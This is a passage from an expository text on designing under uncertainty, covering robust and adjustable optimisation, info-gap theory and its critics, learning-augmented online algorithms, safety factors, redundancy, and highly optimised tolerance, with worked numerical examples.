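The calculation for the lorry assumes that the errors in the crates' weights are independent. If the supplier's scale reads 1 kilogram too low, every crate is a kilogram too heavy and the load exceeds its estimate by 100 kilograms, far more than the 30 in reserve. The formula exp(−Γ²/2n) then doesn't apply, because the average no longer splits into separate factors. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski therefore recommend using an ellipsoid only when there are strong reasons to believe that the errors are random and that extreme values are very rare.

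Engineers who know that errors share a cause can include that cause in the model. Gorissen and colleagues write the coefficients as functions of a few underlying factors, such as temperature, and define the uncertainty set over those factors. If the scale's error is one of them, the robust counterpart will require all 100 kilograms. This is more than the model would require without the shared cause, but the smaller amount would not have protected the design against that error.

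A robust solution can also perform needlessly poorly in ordinary conditions. Robust optimisation compares designs only by their worst-case performance, and several designs may be equal on that measure but perform differently in other conditions. Gorissen and colleagues recommend a second optimisation, proposed by Iancu and Trichakis, that improves nominal performance without worsening the worst case. An engineer who skips this step may blame robust optimisation for avoidable losses in performance.

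The guarantee covers only errors inside the set. The antenna tolerated much larger errors than planned, but the method did not guarantee that it would. *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization*, a 2026 paper, reports how energy plans performed against the supply that actually arrived. Under the nominal plan, the largest shortfall averaged 42.3 per cent of the forecast supply. Robust plans cut the actual cost by more than 1.1 per cent but reduced the shortfall only slightly, to below 40.5 per cent. Enlarging the set reduced it further. Engineers who can't state a range at all need a different approach.

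### Decisions that can wait

Suppose the town with the pumping station can flood in the east or the west, but no storm is large enough to flood both. The basic robust counterpart treats each district as a separate constraint that must hold in its own worst case. The town must therefore buy a full set of fixed pumps for each district, even though the two worst cases can't happen together. If a crew could move one set of pumps to the flooded district in time, the town would need only half as many.

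Adjustable robust optimisation allows for this. The engineer divides the decisions into "here and now" decisions, which can't wait, and "wait and see" decisions, which people make after they learn something about the true conditions. The problem is then to choose x so that, for every condition u in the uncertainty set, some response y keeps the system within its limits:

minimise over x, maximise over u, minimise over y: cost(x, y, u).

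Finding the best response to every possible condition is usually too hard, so engineers often restrict the response to a straight-line rule. For example, they might set a pump's speed to a fixed value plus a multiple of the measured rainfall, and let the optimiser choose both numbers. The optimiser can still choose a constant speed by setting the multiple to zero, so the best worst-case result is at least as good as it would be without adjustment.

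*On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (Schwientek, Teichert and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference for a distillation column that separates methanol from methyl formate. Engineers at the chemical company BASF and a Fraunhofer institute in Germany did the study. The column's height, diameter and heat exchangers had to be fixed in advance, but operators could adjust the heating and the share of condensed vapour returned to the column. The uncertainty set had 28 scenarios that combined different loads, mixtures and errors in the chemical model.

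They scaled the operating cost per tonne so that the most expensive nominal design had a cost of 1.00. Nominal designs cost between 0.90 and 1.00 to run under the forecast conditions, depending on how much the company spent on the column. Robust designs that operators could adjust had worst-case costs between 0.95 and 1.05. Without adjustment, the worst-case costs were between 1.25 and 1.46, so most of the apparent cost of robustness came from assuming that operators would not adjust the controls.

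To isolate the price of robustness, Schwientek and colleagues ran the adjustable designs under the forecast conditions with the best settings for them. Expensive columns lost nothing, because operators could fully make up for the more cautious design. Cheaper columns still lost something, and the cheapest column that could cope with every scenario cost 14 per cent more to build than the cheapest nominal one. When conditions departed from the forecast, each of the five nominal columns they examined failed to meet its limits in between 7 and 15 of the 28 scenarios, even with new settings.

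These figures assume that operators find out which scenario they are in and can respond before the product is spoiled. The longer they take to react, the more the design has to rely on the fixed parts of the column.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

Robust optimisation treats every point in its set alike, however unlikely it is. Stochastic optimisation instead assumes one probability distribution and minimises the average cost, which works well if the distribution is right. Bertsimas and colleagues describe simulations that compared two policies for ordering a shop's stock, one robust and the other calculated for an assumed distribution of demand. The two performed almost identically when the assumed distribution was correct. When only its mean and variance were correct, the robust policy did 10 to 13 per cent better as demand became more variable.

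Distributionally robust optimisation lies between these approaches. The engineer states a set of plausible probability distributions, called an ambiguity set, and chooses the design with the best average performance under the worst of them. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on ordering stock when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

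In the pumping station example, the tuned station had the highest expected value under one set of probabilities and the fast-reacting station under the other. Suppose the engineers consider both sets plausible, along with every mixture of the two. The lowest expected value is then 82.0 for the tuned station, 80.6 for the robust one and 84.8 for the fast-reacting one, so they build the fast-reacting station. The same method becomes maximin if they allow every possible distribution, and expected-value maximisation if they allow only one.

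The choice of ambiguity set therefore matters as much as the choice of Γ. Some engineers include every distribution with a given mean and variance. But Kuhn and colleagues note that very different distributions can have the same mean and variance, so the set always contains some implausible ones. Others include every distribution within a chosen distance of the historical data. They can reduce that distance as data accumulate, until the method becomes ordinary stochastic optimisation. But engineers can't use historical data to estimate how often a new kind of failure will happen, so this method is better suited to uncertainty about demand for stock.

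### Prices in recent engineering studies

Power grids are a demanding test of robust optimisation because a grid that relies on distant wind farms also relies on long transmission lines. In *A Robust Optimization Framework for Energy System Capacity Expansion*, Forghani, Reichenberg and colleagues (2026) planned power plants, hydrogen storage and lines for Germany and its neighbours. They object that engineers usually choose the budget of uncertainty arbitrarily. They simulated when lines would fail and how long repairs would take, then protected the plan against the most severe of these outages instead of setting a budget.

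They compared three plans in 1,000 new simulations at each of three levels of severity. The nominal plan assumed that every line always works. At the highest severity, it left some demand unmet in 41 per cent of the simulations, and in the worst of them the shortfall equalled about seven hours of the whole system's average demand. A second plan followed a common rule that the capacity of each region's own dependable power plants must exceed the region's peak demand. This plan nearly eliminated shortfalls but raised the average cost by 4.7 per cent at the highest severity.

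The robust plan nearly eliminated them too, and its average cost was only 0.1 to 0.2 per cent above the nominal plan's. It did this mostly by moving equipment. The nominal plan had hydrogen storage in five of the 25 regions, while the robust plan for the most severe outages had it in all 25, so a region cut off from its neighbours could draw on its own supply.

The average cost probably understates the cost of robustness, because it includes outages, when the nominal plan does badly. Investment and fixed running costs rose by 0.1 per cent in the mildest case and 1.3 per cent in the most severe. Even 1.3 per cent is a small increase for a plan that prevents such large shortfalls.

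Robustness cost much more in *A Robust Optimization Framework for Flexible Industrial Energy Scheduling*, a 2025 study of a cement plant that buys and sells electricity. With moderate risk aversion, the robust schedule had an expected cost of €266.8, 55 per cent more than the ordinary schedule's €171.6. At the most cautious setting, the worst-case cost fell by only 2 per cent, from €1,248.0 to €1,221.6. The study calls the extra expense moderate, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

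Other studies report the benefit of robustness in the worst case, which readers can mistake for evidence that it sacrifices little performance in normal conditions. In *Adaptive Robust Optimisation for Frequency-Constrained Market Clearing Problem*, a 2026 study of electricity markets, the ordinary schedule cost 37 to 76 per cent more than the robust one when the worst case in the set occurred, at all but the smallest level of uncertainty. A market operator would also want to know the difference on a normal day.

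How much performance a design gives up for protection often depends on whether the system has a good alternative. *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization*, a 2026 tutorial on delivering humanitarian aid, illustrates this with road networks. Avoiding a road that might close adds little distance where other routes are nearly as short, but a great deal where the only alternative is a long detour. The tutorial recommends calculating this loss, the price of robustness, every time. The European grid had many alternatives, since planners could put storage almost anywhere.

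Forghani and colleagues also assumed that lines fail independently of one another and of the weather. In reality, a storm can bring down several lines in the same region, and one failure can overload and disable another line. They acknowledge that omitting these effects may understate the risk. They also treated each link between regions as either fully working or fully out of service, which exaggerates the risk where several parallel lines share the load. They could not tell which error was larger.

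## Deciding how far to trust a forecast

Robust optimisation requires engineers to state a range of errors, but sometimes they have an estimate and no idea how wrong it might be. Two other methods let them choose a design by stating something they are more likely to know. In info-gap theory, they state the lowest performance they can accept. In online algorithms with predictions, a method from computer science, they state how much worse than the optimum the result may be when the forecast is right.

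### The largest error a design can survive

Yakov Ben-Haim, a mechanical engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap theory. The name refers to the gap between what engineers know and what they would need to know to design with confidence. In place of a single uncertainty set, they use a family of nested sets. The smallest contains only the estimate, and each larger one adds conditions further from it. If R(q, u) is the performance of design q under conditions u, and r is the performance the engineers require, the robustness of q is

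α̂(q, r) = the largest α for which R(q, u) ≥ r at every u within α of the estimate.

The engineers then choose the design with the largest α̂. Like Simon's house seller, they want a result that is good enough, but they choose the design that can tolerate the largest error and still achieve it.

Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness*, introduces the idea with a beam supported at both ends. If its length is L, the estimated load per metre is w and the beam fails when the bending moment exceeds M, its robustness is

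8M/L² − w.

For example, a 4-metre beam with an estimated load of 1,000 newtons per metre has an estimated bending moment of 2,000 newton-metres. If it can withstand 3,000, its robustness is 500 newtons per metre, so it holds as long as the load is nowhere more than that amount above the estimate. If it can withstand only 2,000, its robustness is zero.

Robustness is zero whenever the requirement equals the predicted performance, because the smallest error in the wrong direction causes failure. Lowering the requirement lets the design tolerate a larger error. Ben-Haim and Cogan use "cost of robustness" to mean the performance that engineers give up for each extra unit of tolerated error.

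This trade-off differs between designs. Suppose the town's engineers have two designs for the pumping station and a rough estimate of how much silt the storm water carries. If that estimate is off by α, station A is sure to pump at least 10 − 3α and station B at least 8 − α (again, invented figures). The engineers find the largest error each design tolerates by setting its guaranteed performance equal to the requirement r, which gives (10 − r)/3 for A and 8 − r for B.

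| Required performance | Error A tolerates | Error B tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.33 | Fails even with no error |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 3 |

The two designs are equally robust when the town requires a performance of 7. A is more robust if the town needs more than that, and B if it needs less. A has the better nominal performance, but each unit of tolerated error lowers its performance by three units, compared with one for B.

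Engineers often face this choice when a new technology competes with an established one. Ben-Haim and Cogan describe an elastic part that has to move at least a certain distance under a load. The engineers predict that a new design will move 6 units and the established one 3, but they consider the new design's stiffness three times as uncertain. The new design is more robust if the part has to move more than about 2.4 units, and the established one is more robust if it has to move less.

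The result depends on that factor of three. If the engineers considered both designs equally uncertain, the new one would be more robust at every requirement. With info-gap theory, they don't have to say how large the error could be, but they still have to judge how uncertain one design is compared with another.

### The dispute over info-gap theory

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich proved in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007) that info-gap theory is a form of maximin, although Ben-Haim had presented it as radically different from all other theories for decisions under uncertainty. In the proof, the engineer chooses a design and a value of α together, and the design then faces the worst conditions within α of the estimate. The payoff is α if the design still meets the requirement and 0 if it does not. The highest worst-case payoff is therefore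 the largest error that any of the designs can withstand, which is the quantity info-gap theory maximises.

Ben-Haim (2010) replied that the two methods can lead to different decisions. Suppose the engineers think the error in the silt estimate could be as large as 2. Station A then guarantees a performance of 4 and B guarantees 6, so B is the maximin choice. If the town requires 7.5, neither station can guarantee it, but A provides it for errors up to 0.83 and B only up to 0.5, so A is the info-gap choice. Ben-Haim conceded that an observer can always describe an info-gap choice as a maximin one by supposing that the decision maker believed in a suitable limit on the error.

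Both are right, because Sniedovich applies maximin to the error a design tolerates, while Ben-Haim applies it to the design's performance. The proof does refute the claim that info-gap theory is radically new. The theory is still useful, because an engineer who knows the legal minimum but not the range of errors can use it and can't use maximin on performance.

The example also shows a risk in choosing A. If the error reaches 2, A falls 3.5 short of the requirement and B only 1.5. Info-gap theory treats all failures alike, regardless of size. This suits a beam, which either holds or breaks, better than a pumping station, where a larger shortfall means a deeper flood.

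Sniedovich's other, more damaging objection is that the theory examines only the neighbourhood of the estimate. The calculation starts at the estimate and stops at the nearest error that causes failure, so nothing beyond that error affects the ranking. Suppose design C fails only when the error is between 1 and 1.1, while design D works up to 1.2 and fails at every larger error. Info-gap theory ranks D higher, even if errors of 5 or 10 are realistic and C would work at errors that large.

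The answer can also depend heavily on the estimate. Sniedovich gives an example with two investments and a required return of 10. If the estimated returns are 16 and 14, the theory recommends putting 60 per cent of the money in the first investment. As the estimates move from 10 and 20 to 20 and 10, the recommended share rises from zero to 100 per cent. People who don't much trust their estimates therefore have little reason to follow any one of these recommendations.

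Ben-Haim replied that the nested sets usually grow without limit, so the theory isn't confined to small errors, and that it doesn't assume the estimate is correct. This doesn't answer the objection, because the sets all grow outwards from the estimate and what happens beyond the first failure still doesn't affect the result.

Ben-Haim's better reply is a group of results called proxy theorems, which show that, under certain conditions, any change that makes a design more robust also makes it more likely to succeed, even though nobody knows the probability. But engineers who know very little may be unable to check those conditions, and the conditions can fail, as they do for C and D if large errors are common. D is then more robust than C but less likely to work.

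Sniedovich's *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* (2010) equates the measure with an older one, the radius of stability, which is roughly the distance from normal conditions to the nearest failure. This distance is useful when the estimate is rough but probably not far off. When the estimate may be far off, engineers should at least repeat the calculation from several other estimates, as Sniedovich advises, and check whether the same design still comes out best.

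### An engine that can idle or shut down

In an info-gap analysis, engineers choose a design once. Many other decisions recur while a system runs, each with its own forecast. An online algorithm is a rule for making such decisions without knowing what will happen next.

Suppose an engine has finished one job and is waiting for another. Idling costs 1 per minute, and shutting it down and restarting it costs 100. Someone who knew the length of the wait in advance would idle the engine through a wait shorter than 100 minutes and otherwise shut it down at once. The best possible cost is therefore the smaller of 100 and the length of the wait in minutes. When the wait is unknown, this is the ski-rental problem from computer science, in which a skier who doesn't know how long the season will last has to decide when to stop renting skis and buy a pair.

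They judge a rule by the ratio of its cost to the best possible cost. Without a forecast, the best fixed rule is to idle for 100 minutes and then shut down. In the worst case this costs 200 when 100 was possible, a ratio of 2. Shutting down earlier is worse because the next job may arrive just afterwards. A rule that shuts down after 50 minutes can cost 150 when 50 was possible, a ratio of 3. Shutting down later is worse because the wait may be long.

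Now suppose the operator has a forecast of the wait. The operator could trust it completely, shutting down at once if the forecast is 100 minutes or more and idling otherwise. This gives a ratio of 1 whenever the forecast is right. But if the forecast is 20 minutes and the wait lasts 10,000, the engine idles throughout and costs 100 times as much as shutting down at once would have. The ratio grows without limit as the wait gets longer.

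*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024; first presented in 2018) describes a rule between these extremes and measures it by two numbers. Consistency is the highest ratio the rule can produce when the forecast is exactly right. Robustness is the highest ratio it can produce however wrong the forecast is. Lower robustness is better here, unlike in info-gap theory, because the number measures cost.

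The operator chooses a number λ between 0 and 1, and a smaller λ means more trust in the forecast. If the restart cost is b, the rule is:

- If the forecast wait is b or more, shut down after λb minutes.
- If the forecast wait is less than b, shut down after b/λ minutes.

If a long forecast is right, the engine idles for λb minutes before shutting off, and the later restart counts as another b minutes of idling. The total is (1 + λ)b, and the best possible total is b, so the ratio is 1 + λ. If a short forecast is right, the next job arrives while the engine is still idling, so the ratio is 1. The consistency is the larger of these ratios, 1 + λ.

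A forecast of a long wait does most harm when the next job arrives just after the engine shuts down. The cost is then λb + b, while the lowest possible cost was λb, a ratio of 1 + 1/λ. A forecast of a short wait does most harm when the wait outlasts b/λ minutes, because the engine idles for all that time and then still has to restart. The cost is then b/λ + b, while the lowest possible cost was b, which gives the same ratio.

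For a restart cost of 100, the rule works out as follows:

| λ | Shutdown after a long forecast | Shutdown after a short forecast | Highest ratio if the forecast is right | Highest ratio if it may be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 minutes | 500 minutes | 1.2 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 50 minutes | 200 minutes | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 80 minutes | 125 minutes | 1.8 | 2.25 |
| 1 (forecast ignored) | 100 minutes | 100 minutes | 2 | 2 |

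Setting λ = 0.5 lowers the bound from 2 to 1.5 when the forecast is right and raises it from 2 to 3 when the forecast is wrong. If the ratio always reaches these bounds and the forecast is right in a share p of cases, the average ratio is 1.5p + 3(1 − p), which is below 2 only if p exceeds two thirds. An operator may know whether forecasts are right that often without knowing how large their errors are.

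Small errors do less harm. Kumar and colleagues proved that the ratio is also at most 1 + λ + error / ((1 − λ) × best possible cost). With λ = 0.5 and a best possible cost of 100, the ratio is at most 1.5 if the forecast is perfect and at most 1.7 if it is wrong by 10 minutes.

### Why no rule avoids the trade-off

Wei and Zhang (2020) show in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* that no fixed rule can achieve 1.5 when the forecast is right and still do better than 3 when it is wrong. Suppose the forecast is a very long wait. To keep the cost within 150 if the forecast is right, the rule has to shut the engine down by minute 50. But the next job may arrive just after the shutdown, and the cost is then 150, three times the 50 that was possible. The same argument works for any λ. A consistency of 1 + λ requires a shutdown by minute λb, so the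 robustness is at least 1 + 1/λ.

Choosing the shutdown time at random improves both numbers but leaves a trade-off. Without a forecast, the best random rule has an average ratio of about 1.58 in the worst case. If the operator accepts a worst-case average ratio of 3, a random rule can achieve about 1.22 when the forecast is right. Wei and Zhang proved that no random rule with the same worst-case limit can do better.

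They found a harsher trade-off in scheduling jobs of unknown length on one computer to keep the sum of their finishing times low. Giving every unfinished job an equal share of the processor needs no forecast, and the resulting total is always less than twice the best possible. But a rule that achieves the best possible total whenever its forecasts are right can, when they are wrong, produce a total as high as the best possible multiplied by the number of jobs, or 50 times the best possible for 50 jobs.

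Computer caches are an encouraging exception. A cache holds a limited number of items in fast memory, so to bring in a new item it has to discard an old one that a program may soon need again. *Robustifying Learning-Augmented Caching Efficiently without Compromising 1-Consistency* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that loses nothing when its forecasts are right. For a cache of 100 items, its worst-case ratio is about 12.4, compared with about 5.2 for the best method that uses no forecast. Caches probably allow this because discarding the wrong item causes only one reload, and the system discovers the mistake when a program asks for the item. Protection against bad forecasts can require little sacrifice in performance when each mistake is small and soon discovered.

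### Forecasts that are nearly right

Consistency measures how well a rule performs when the forecast is perfect, and robustness measures how well it performs when the forecast is arbitrarily bad, but most forecasts are somewhere in between. A rule with the best possible combination of the two can still perform badly when the forecast is slightly wrong, according to the survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026).

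In the engine example, a change that protects against large forecast errors can nearly double the cost of a small one. After a short forecast, the rule with λ = 0.5 idles for up to 200 minutes. Shutting down after 100 minutes instead would reduce the worst ratio from 3 to 2, and it would add no cost if the forecast were right, because the next job would already have arrived. But if the forecast is 95 minutes and the wait lasts 101, shutting down at 100 minutes costs 200, while continuing to idle costs 101.

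Li, Christianson and Li (2025), in *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, designed rules that make the best trade-off for each forecast. For the problem of deciding when to sell something whose price keeps changing, they also designed a version that tolerates small forecast errors. They tested it by choosing a day each month to sell a unit of a stock-market volatility index, using the previous month's highest price as the forecast. Over 60 months it earned 87.2 per cent of the best possible proceeds, compared with 85.7 per cent for their rule without the tolerance and between 82.4 and 84.4 per cent for the older rules and for trusting the forecast blindly.

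### Tests on phones, batteries and electricity bills

Li and colleagues also tested a randomized version of the engine rule on a computing device deciding when to sleep. They took the idle periods from records of a Nexus 5 smartphone and used a hard drive with four power states. Their rule used less energy than two older rules and blind trust in the forecast, except when the forecasts were very good, when blind trust used the least. The bad forecasts had random errors a thousand times larger than those in the good ones, so we can learn little from the test about forecasts of ordinary quality.

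Operators of large batteries on the power grid depend on much longer forecasts. Each charge and discharge earns money but wears the battery, so operators have to weigh today's revenue against revenue the battery could earn years later. Umenberger and Rasmussen (2026), in *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization*, let the operator decide how far total revenue may fall below what following the forecast would earn. Within that limit, their algorithm takes the most robust action. But because the limit is relative to what following the forecast would earn, it offers little protection when the forecast is poor.

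Bibbens, Lechowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Peak-Aware One-Way Trading*, simulated a large electricity customer that must buy a fixed amount of energy over 96 quarter-hours. The customer pays the market price plus a charge based on its largest single purchase. Buying heavily when the price is low increases that charge, and the customer cannot reduce it later. As a forecast, they used the best plan for the prices the market had set the day before.

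In 1,000 simulations for each of four US grid regions, the forecasts were good, and the rules that used them came within about 20 per cent of the best possible cost on average. A simple protection against bad forecasts is to average the forecast's plan with a cautious one, but the customer still makes half of any badly timed large purchase. Bibbens and colleagues instead limit how much the customer can spend by following the forecast. At a middle level of trust, the ratio of cost to the best possible cost was about 22 per cent lower than with averaging, and close to the ratio from trusting the forecast completely.

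They then replaced part of the forecast with the worst possible advice. The costs of blind trust and of averaging rose in proportion to the share of bad advice, while the cost of their rule rose more slowly. In these tests, protecting against bad forecasts added little cost when the forecasts were good.

The mathematical guarantee is much less impressive. With the settings used in the tests, it limits the cost to at most about 4.7 times the best possible when the forecast is perfect, and about 131 times when it is arbitrarily bad. Even the worst possible buying schedule would cost no more than 288 times the best possible, as long as prices stayed within the assumed range. The bounds are so high because they allow for prices that fall to zero just after the customer buys at the top of the range. A customer deciding whether to use the rule would learn more from the tests with bad advice than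 from the guarantee.

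## Safety margins, spare capacity and the hazards they miss

Long before computers could solve a robust counterpart, engineers protected structures against the unexpected by making parts stronger than the forecast load required or by installing two parts where one would do. Both methods remain standard because they are simple and because extra strength helps whatever the reason for the extra load. They help much less when one cause disables several parts at once, or when the danger isn't a heavier load.

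### Safety factors

A safety factor is a part's strength divided by the load the engineer expects it to carry. A cable that breaks at 200 kilonewtons and normally carries 100 has a safety factor of 2.

The same factor can give very different protection. Suppose the strengths of such cables and the loads on them vary independently, and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). If their standard deviations are s and l, the chance that a cable breaks depends only on

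(average strength − average load) / √(s² + l²).

With s = 10 and l = 20, this ratio is about 4.5, and roughly 4 cables in a million break. With s = 40 and l = 30, the ratio is 2 and about 2.3 per cent of cables break, although the safety factor is still 2. To choose a factor sensibly, an engineer needs either data on the spread or long experience with the same material in the same use.

### The price of a margin in rocket shells

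Safety margins make a rocket's structure heavier, so the rocket can carry less payload. Much of a rocket's body is a thin-walled cylinder, and the thrust below and the weight above squeeze it lengthwise. Such a shell usually fails by buckling, in which the wall suddenly folds at a load well below the one that would crush the metal.

*On the Development of Shell Buckling Knockdown Factors* reports that the many cylindrical shells tested between the 1920s and the early 1970s typically buckled at much lower loads than theory predicted. The theory assumed perfect geometry and idealised end supports. Von Kármán and Tsien, Donnell and Wan, and Koiter traced the difference to small imperfections. A slight dent puts part of the wall out of line with the load, so the load bends the wall there. The bending deepens the dent, which makes the load bend the wall further.

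Designers allow for this by multiplying the theoretical strength by a "knockdown factor". NASA's design guide SP-8007, first issued in 1965, gives this factor for a plain cylinder with radius R and wall thickness t:

1 − 0.901(1 − exp(−√(R/t)/16)).

For a radius of 2 metres and a wall of 5 millimetres, R/t is 400 and its square root is 20. The exponential is exp(−1.25), or about 0.29, and the factor is about 0.36, so the designer can count on only 36 per cent of the theoretical strength. The factor falls from 0.58 at an R/t of 100 to 0.22 at an R/t of 1,000, because a dent of a given depth matters more in a thinner wall.

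The added weight is easy to estimate for a plain cylinder. The stress at which it buckles is proportional to t/R, and the area of metal carrying that stress is proportional to Rt, so the buckling load is proportional to t². To make up for a factor of 0.36, the designer needs a wall 1/√0.36, or about 1.67, times as thick as a perfect shell would need, which makes the shell about 67 per cent heavier.

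Most of that weight may well be necessary, because nobody can build a perfect shell, just as nobody could build the nominally optimal antenna. Only the strength beyond what the imperfections in today's shells require is wasted. The formula follows the low end of old test results, so a shell made more accurately in a modern factory may be thicker than it needs to be. If tests justified a factor of 0.5 for the shell in this example, its wall could be about 15 per cent thinner.

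NASA set up its Shell Buckling Knockdown Factor project to replace the old factors with better-founded ones. Its engineers squeeze large cylinders, check their computer models against the results, and then use the models to develop design guidelines. NASA's *Buckling Test and Analysis of the 8-Foot-Diameter Sandwich Composite Cylinder* describes one such test, from December 2017. NASA also drew on the project for the second revision of its guide *Buckling of Thin-Walled Circular Cylinders* (2020), saying that designers needed guidance that accounts for current structures, materials and computational tools.

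A factor based on measured imperfections can be less cautious without reducing safety, provided that factories keep making shells as accurately as the ones tested. Engineers can also reduce some margins by correcting errors as they happen, as in some computer chips, but they can't do this for a rocket that buckles in flight.

### Spare parts and common causes

Redundancy means installing more parts than the system needs, so that it keeps working when one fails. If each of n duplicates fails with probability p, and the failures are independent, the probability that all of them fail is

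pⁿ.

If a pump has a 1 per cent chance of failing during a storm, the chance that two pumps both fail is 1 in 10,000, and the chance that three all fail is 1 in a million. Buying a second pump is usually far cheaper than making one pump a hundred times more reliable.

Networks can gain from redundancy in a similar way. According to *Cost-effective network robustness* (2023), the best layout for a fixed number of redundant links is a set of junctions joined by chains of roughly equal length. A place on a chain is cut off only if the chain breaks on both sides of it. Doubling the number of redundant links halves the length of each chain and so roughly halves the chance of a break on each side, which reduces the average risk of disconnection to about a quarter.

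Both calculations multiply probabilities, which is valid only when the failures are independent. But both pumps could fail together if they share a power line, as in the earlier example, if their room floods, or if a technician makes the same mistake on both.

Engineers can include such common causes by splitting p into two parts. Let β be the share of a pump's failures that would also disable its duplicates. The probability that all n pumps fail is then roughly

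βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, two pumps fail together with probability 0.00108, almost 11 times the 0.0001 that the simple formula gives. A third pump reduces this only to 0.00100, because the first term doesn't depend on n. The town would do better to spend the money on a separate power line.

### Highly optimised tolerance

Protection can also fail because engineers put most of it where they expected trouble. The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle developed this idea into a theory called highly optimised tolerance. They argued that optimising a system to perform well despite known hazards makes it robust to those hazards but extremely sensitive to design flaws and to hazards nobody planned for.

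The main example in Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* is a simplified forest on a square grid. Each cell holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands somewhere, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to it. The forester wants as many trees as possible to survive. A forester who plants at random on a large grid does best by filling roughly 59 per cent of the cells, because at higher densities most trees belong to one connected group.

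A forester who knows where sparks usually land can do much better. Carlson and Doyle added trees to a 32-by-32 grid one at a time, placing each in the cell that most increased the expected harvest. This produced a dense forest divided by firebreaks, with small patches where sparks were common and large ones where they were rare. On average, more than 90 per cent of the grid still held trees after a spark.

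This forest is brittle in two ways. A single tree growing in a firebreak lets a fire spread to the next patch. If sparks land evenly across the forest instead of where the forester expected them, large fires become more common than small ones. In a random forest, small changes hardly affect the sizes of the fires. Carlson and Doyle note that designers can protect against flaws or multiple sparks by accepting a lower yield. In Doyle's own field, a conservation law imposes a stricter trade-off, since feedback that suppresses some disturbances must amplify others.

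### Probability, loss and resources

A simpler version of the theory leaves out the map. Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, describe a model in which each hazard i has a probability pᵢ, the designer spends resources rᵢ on it, and the resulting loss lᵢ falls as rᵢ rises. The designer minimises the expected loss,

p₁l₁ + p₂l₂ + … + pₙlₙ,

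without spending more than a total of R.

Suppose a forester has 16 barriers for three equally long strips of woodland, and sparks hit the strips in the ratio 100 to 25 to 1 (again, invented figures). Spreading r barriers evenly along a strip limits a fire to about 1/r of it. An extra barrier then reduces the expected loss by about p/r², where p is the probability that a spark hits that strip. If p/r² were larger in one strip than in another, the forester could reduce the total expected loss by moving a barrier to that strip, so in the best layout p/r² is the same everywhere. The number of barriers is therefore proportional to the square root of the probability, which gives 10, 5 and 1.

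| Strip | Relative chance of a spark | Barriers, optimised | Loss, optimised | Loss with barriers shared equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Second | 25 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Average if the forecast is right | | | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Average if sparks are equally likely everywhere | | | 0.43 | 0.19 |

Optimising cuts the average loss by about a third if the forecast is right. If sparks are in fact equally likely in all three strips, the optimised forest loses more than twice as much as the one with equal protection. If the forester had put the chance of a spark in the third strip at zero, that strip would have had no barriers. Analysts think of Epstein's improbable events and then set them aside, so an optimised design likewise has no protection against them.

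In d dimensions, Manning and colleagues take the loss to be roughly proportional to r⁻ᵈ, because barriers have one dimension fewer than the area they divide. The same reasoning makes r proportional to p^(1/(1+d)). Substituting this into the loss makes p proportional to l^(−(1+1/d)). If there are enough events of different sizes, the share of events with a loss of at least l is then proportional to

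l^(−1/d).

Statisticians call this a power law. In a forest, d is 2 and the exponent is 1/2, so fires at least four times as large are half as common. Under a bell curve, very large fires would be far rarer.

### What a cautious forester gives up

Maximising the average harvest can leave a forest open to disaster even when the forecast is perfect and the firebreaks have no gaps. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, therefore gave the forester a dislike of large losses. If a fire destroys a share s of the forest, the forester values the outcome at

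(1 − s)^α / α.

With α = 1 this is ordinary yield maximisation, and losing half the forest is five times as bad as losing a tenth. With α = −3 it is about 19 times as bad, and with α = −5 about 45 times. For any negative α, losing the whole forest is infinitely bad.

On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, the average yield was 0.904 with α = 1, 0.900 with α = −3 and 0.888 with α = −5. The most cautious forester, with α = −5, therefore gave up less than 2 per cent of the average yield to make very large fires much rarer and eliminate total loss. Newman and colleagues warn that the trade-off could be worse in other models or where firebreaks are expensive.

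They also conjectured that the cautious forest would better withstand gaps in firebreaks and changes in the pattern of sparks, because its largest patches are smaller. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

### Do real disasters fit the theory?

Carlson and Doyle thought highly optimised tolerance could explain why the sizes of fires, blackouts and other disasters seem to follow power laws. The evidence for this is weak.

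Newman and colleagues found that the optimised forest gives an exponent of 3/2, while measurements of real fires gave about 1/2. When the size threshold is quadrupled, the number of fires above it falls to an eighth with an exponent of 3/2, but only to a half with 1/2. Manning and colleagues replied that 3/2 applies where barriers are dense and fires small, and 1/2 where barriers are sparse and fires large. They considered 1/2 the right comparison because records mostly cover large fires, and they reported good agreement for wildfires, web files and power outages. They had no clear example of the 3/2 case. Their explanation is reasonable, but allowing both exponents makes the theory harder to refute.

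The data also may not follow power laws at all. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) tested 24 data sets that researchers had described as following power laws. Forest fires and web transfers failed the test. Blackouts passed, but the fit used only the largest 59 of 211 blackouts, and other distributions were also plausible. *Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions* (2012) examined 36,748 fires in Italy, found only 51 that could follow a power law, and dismissed the fit as spurious.

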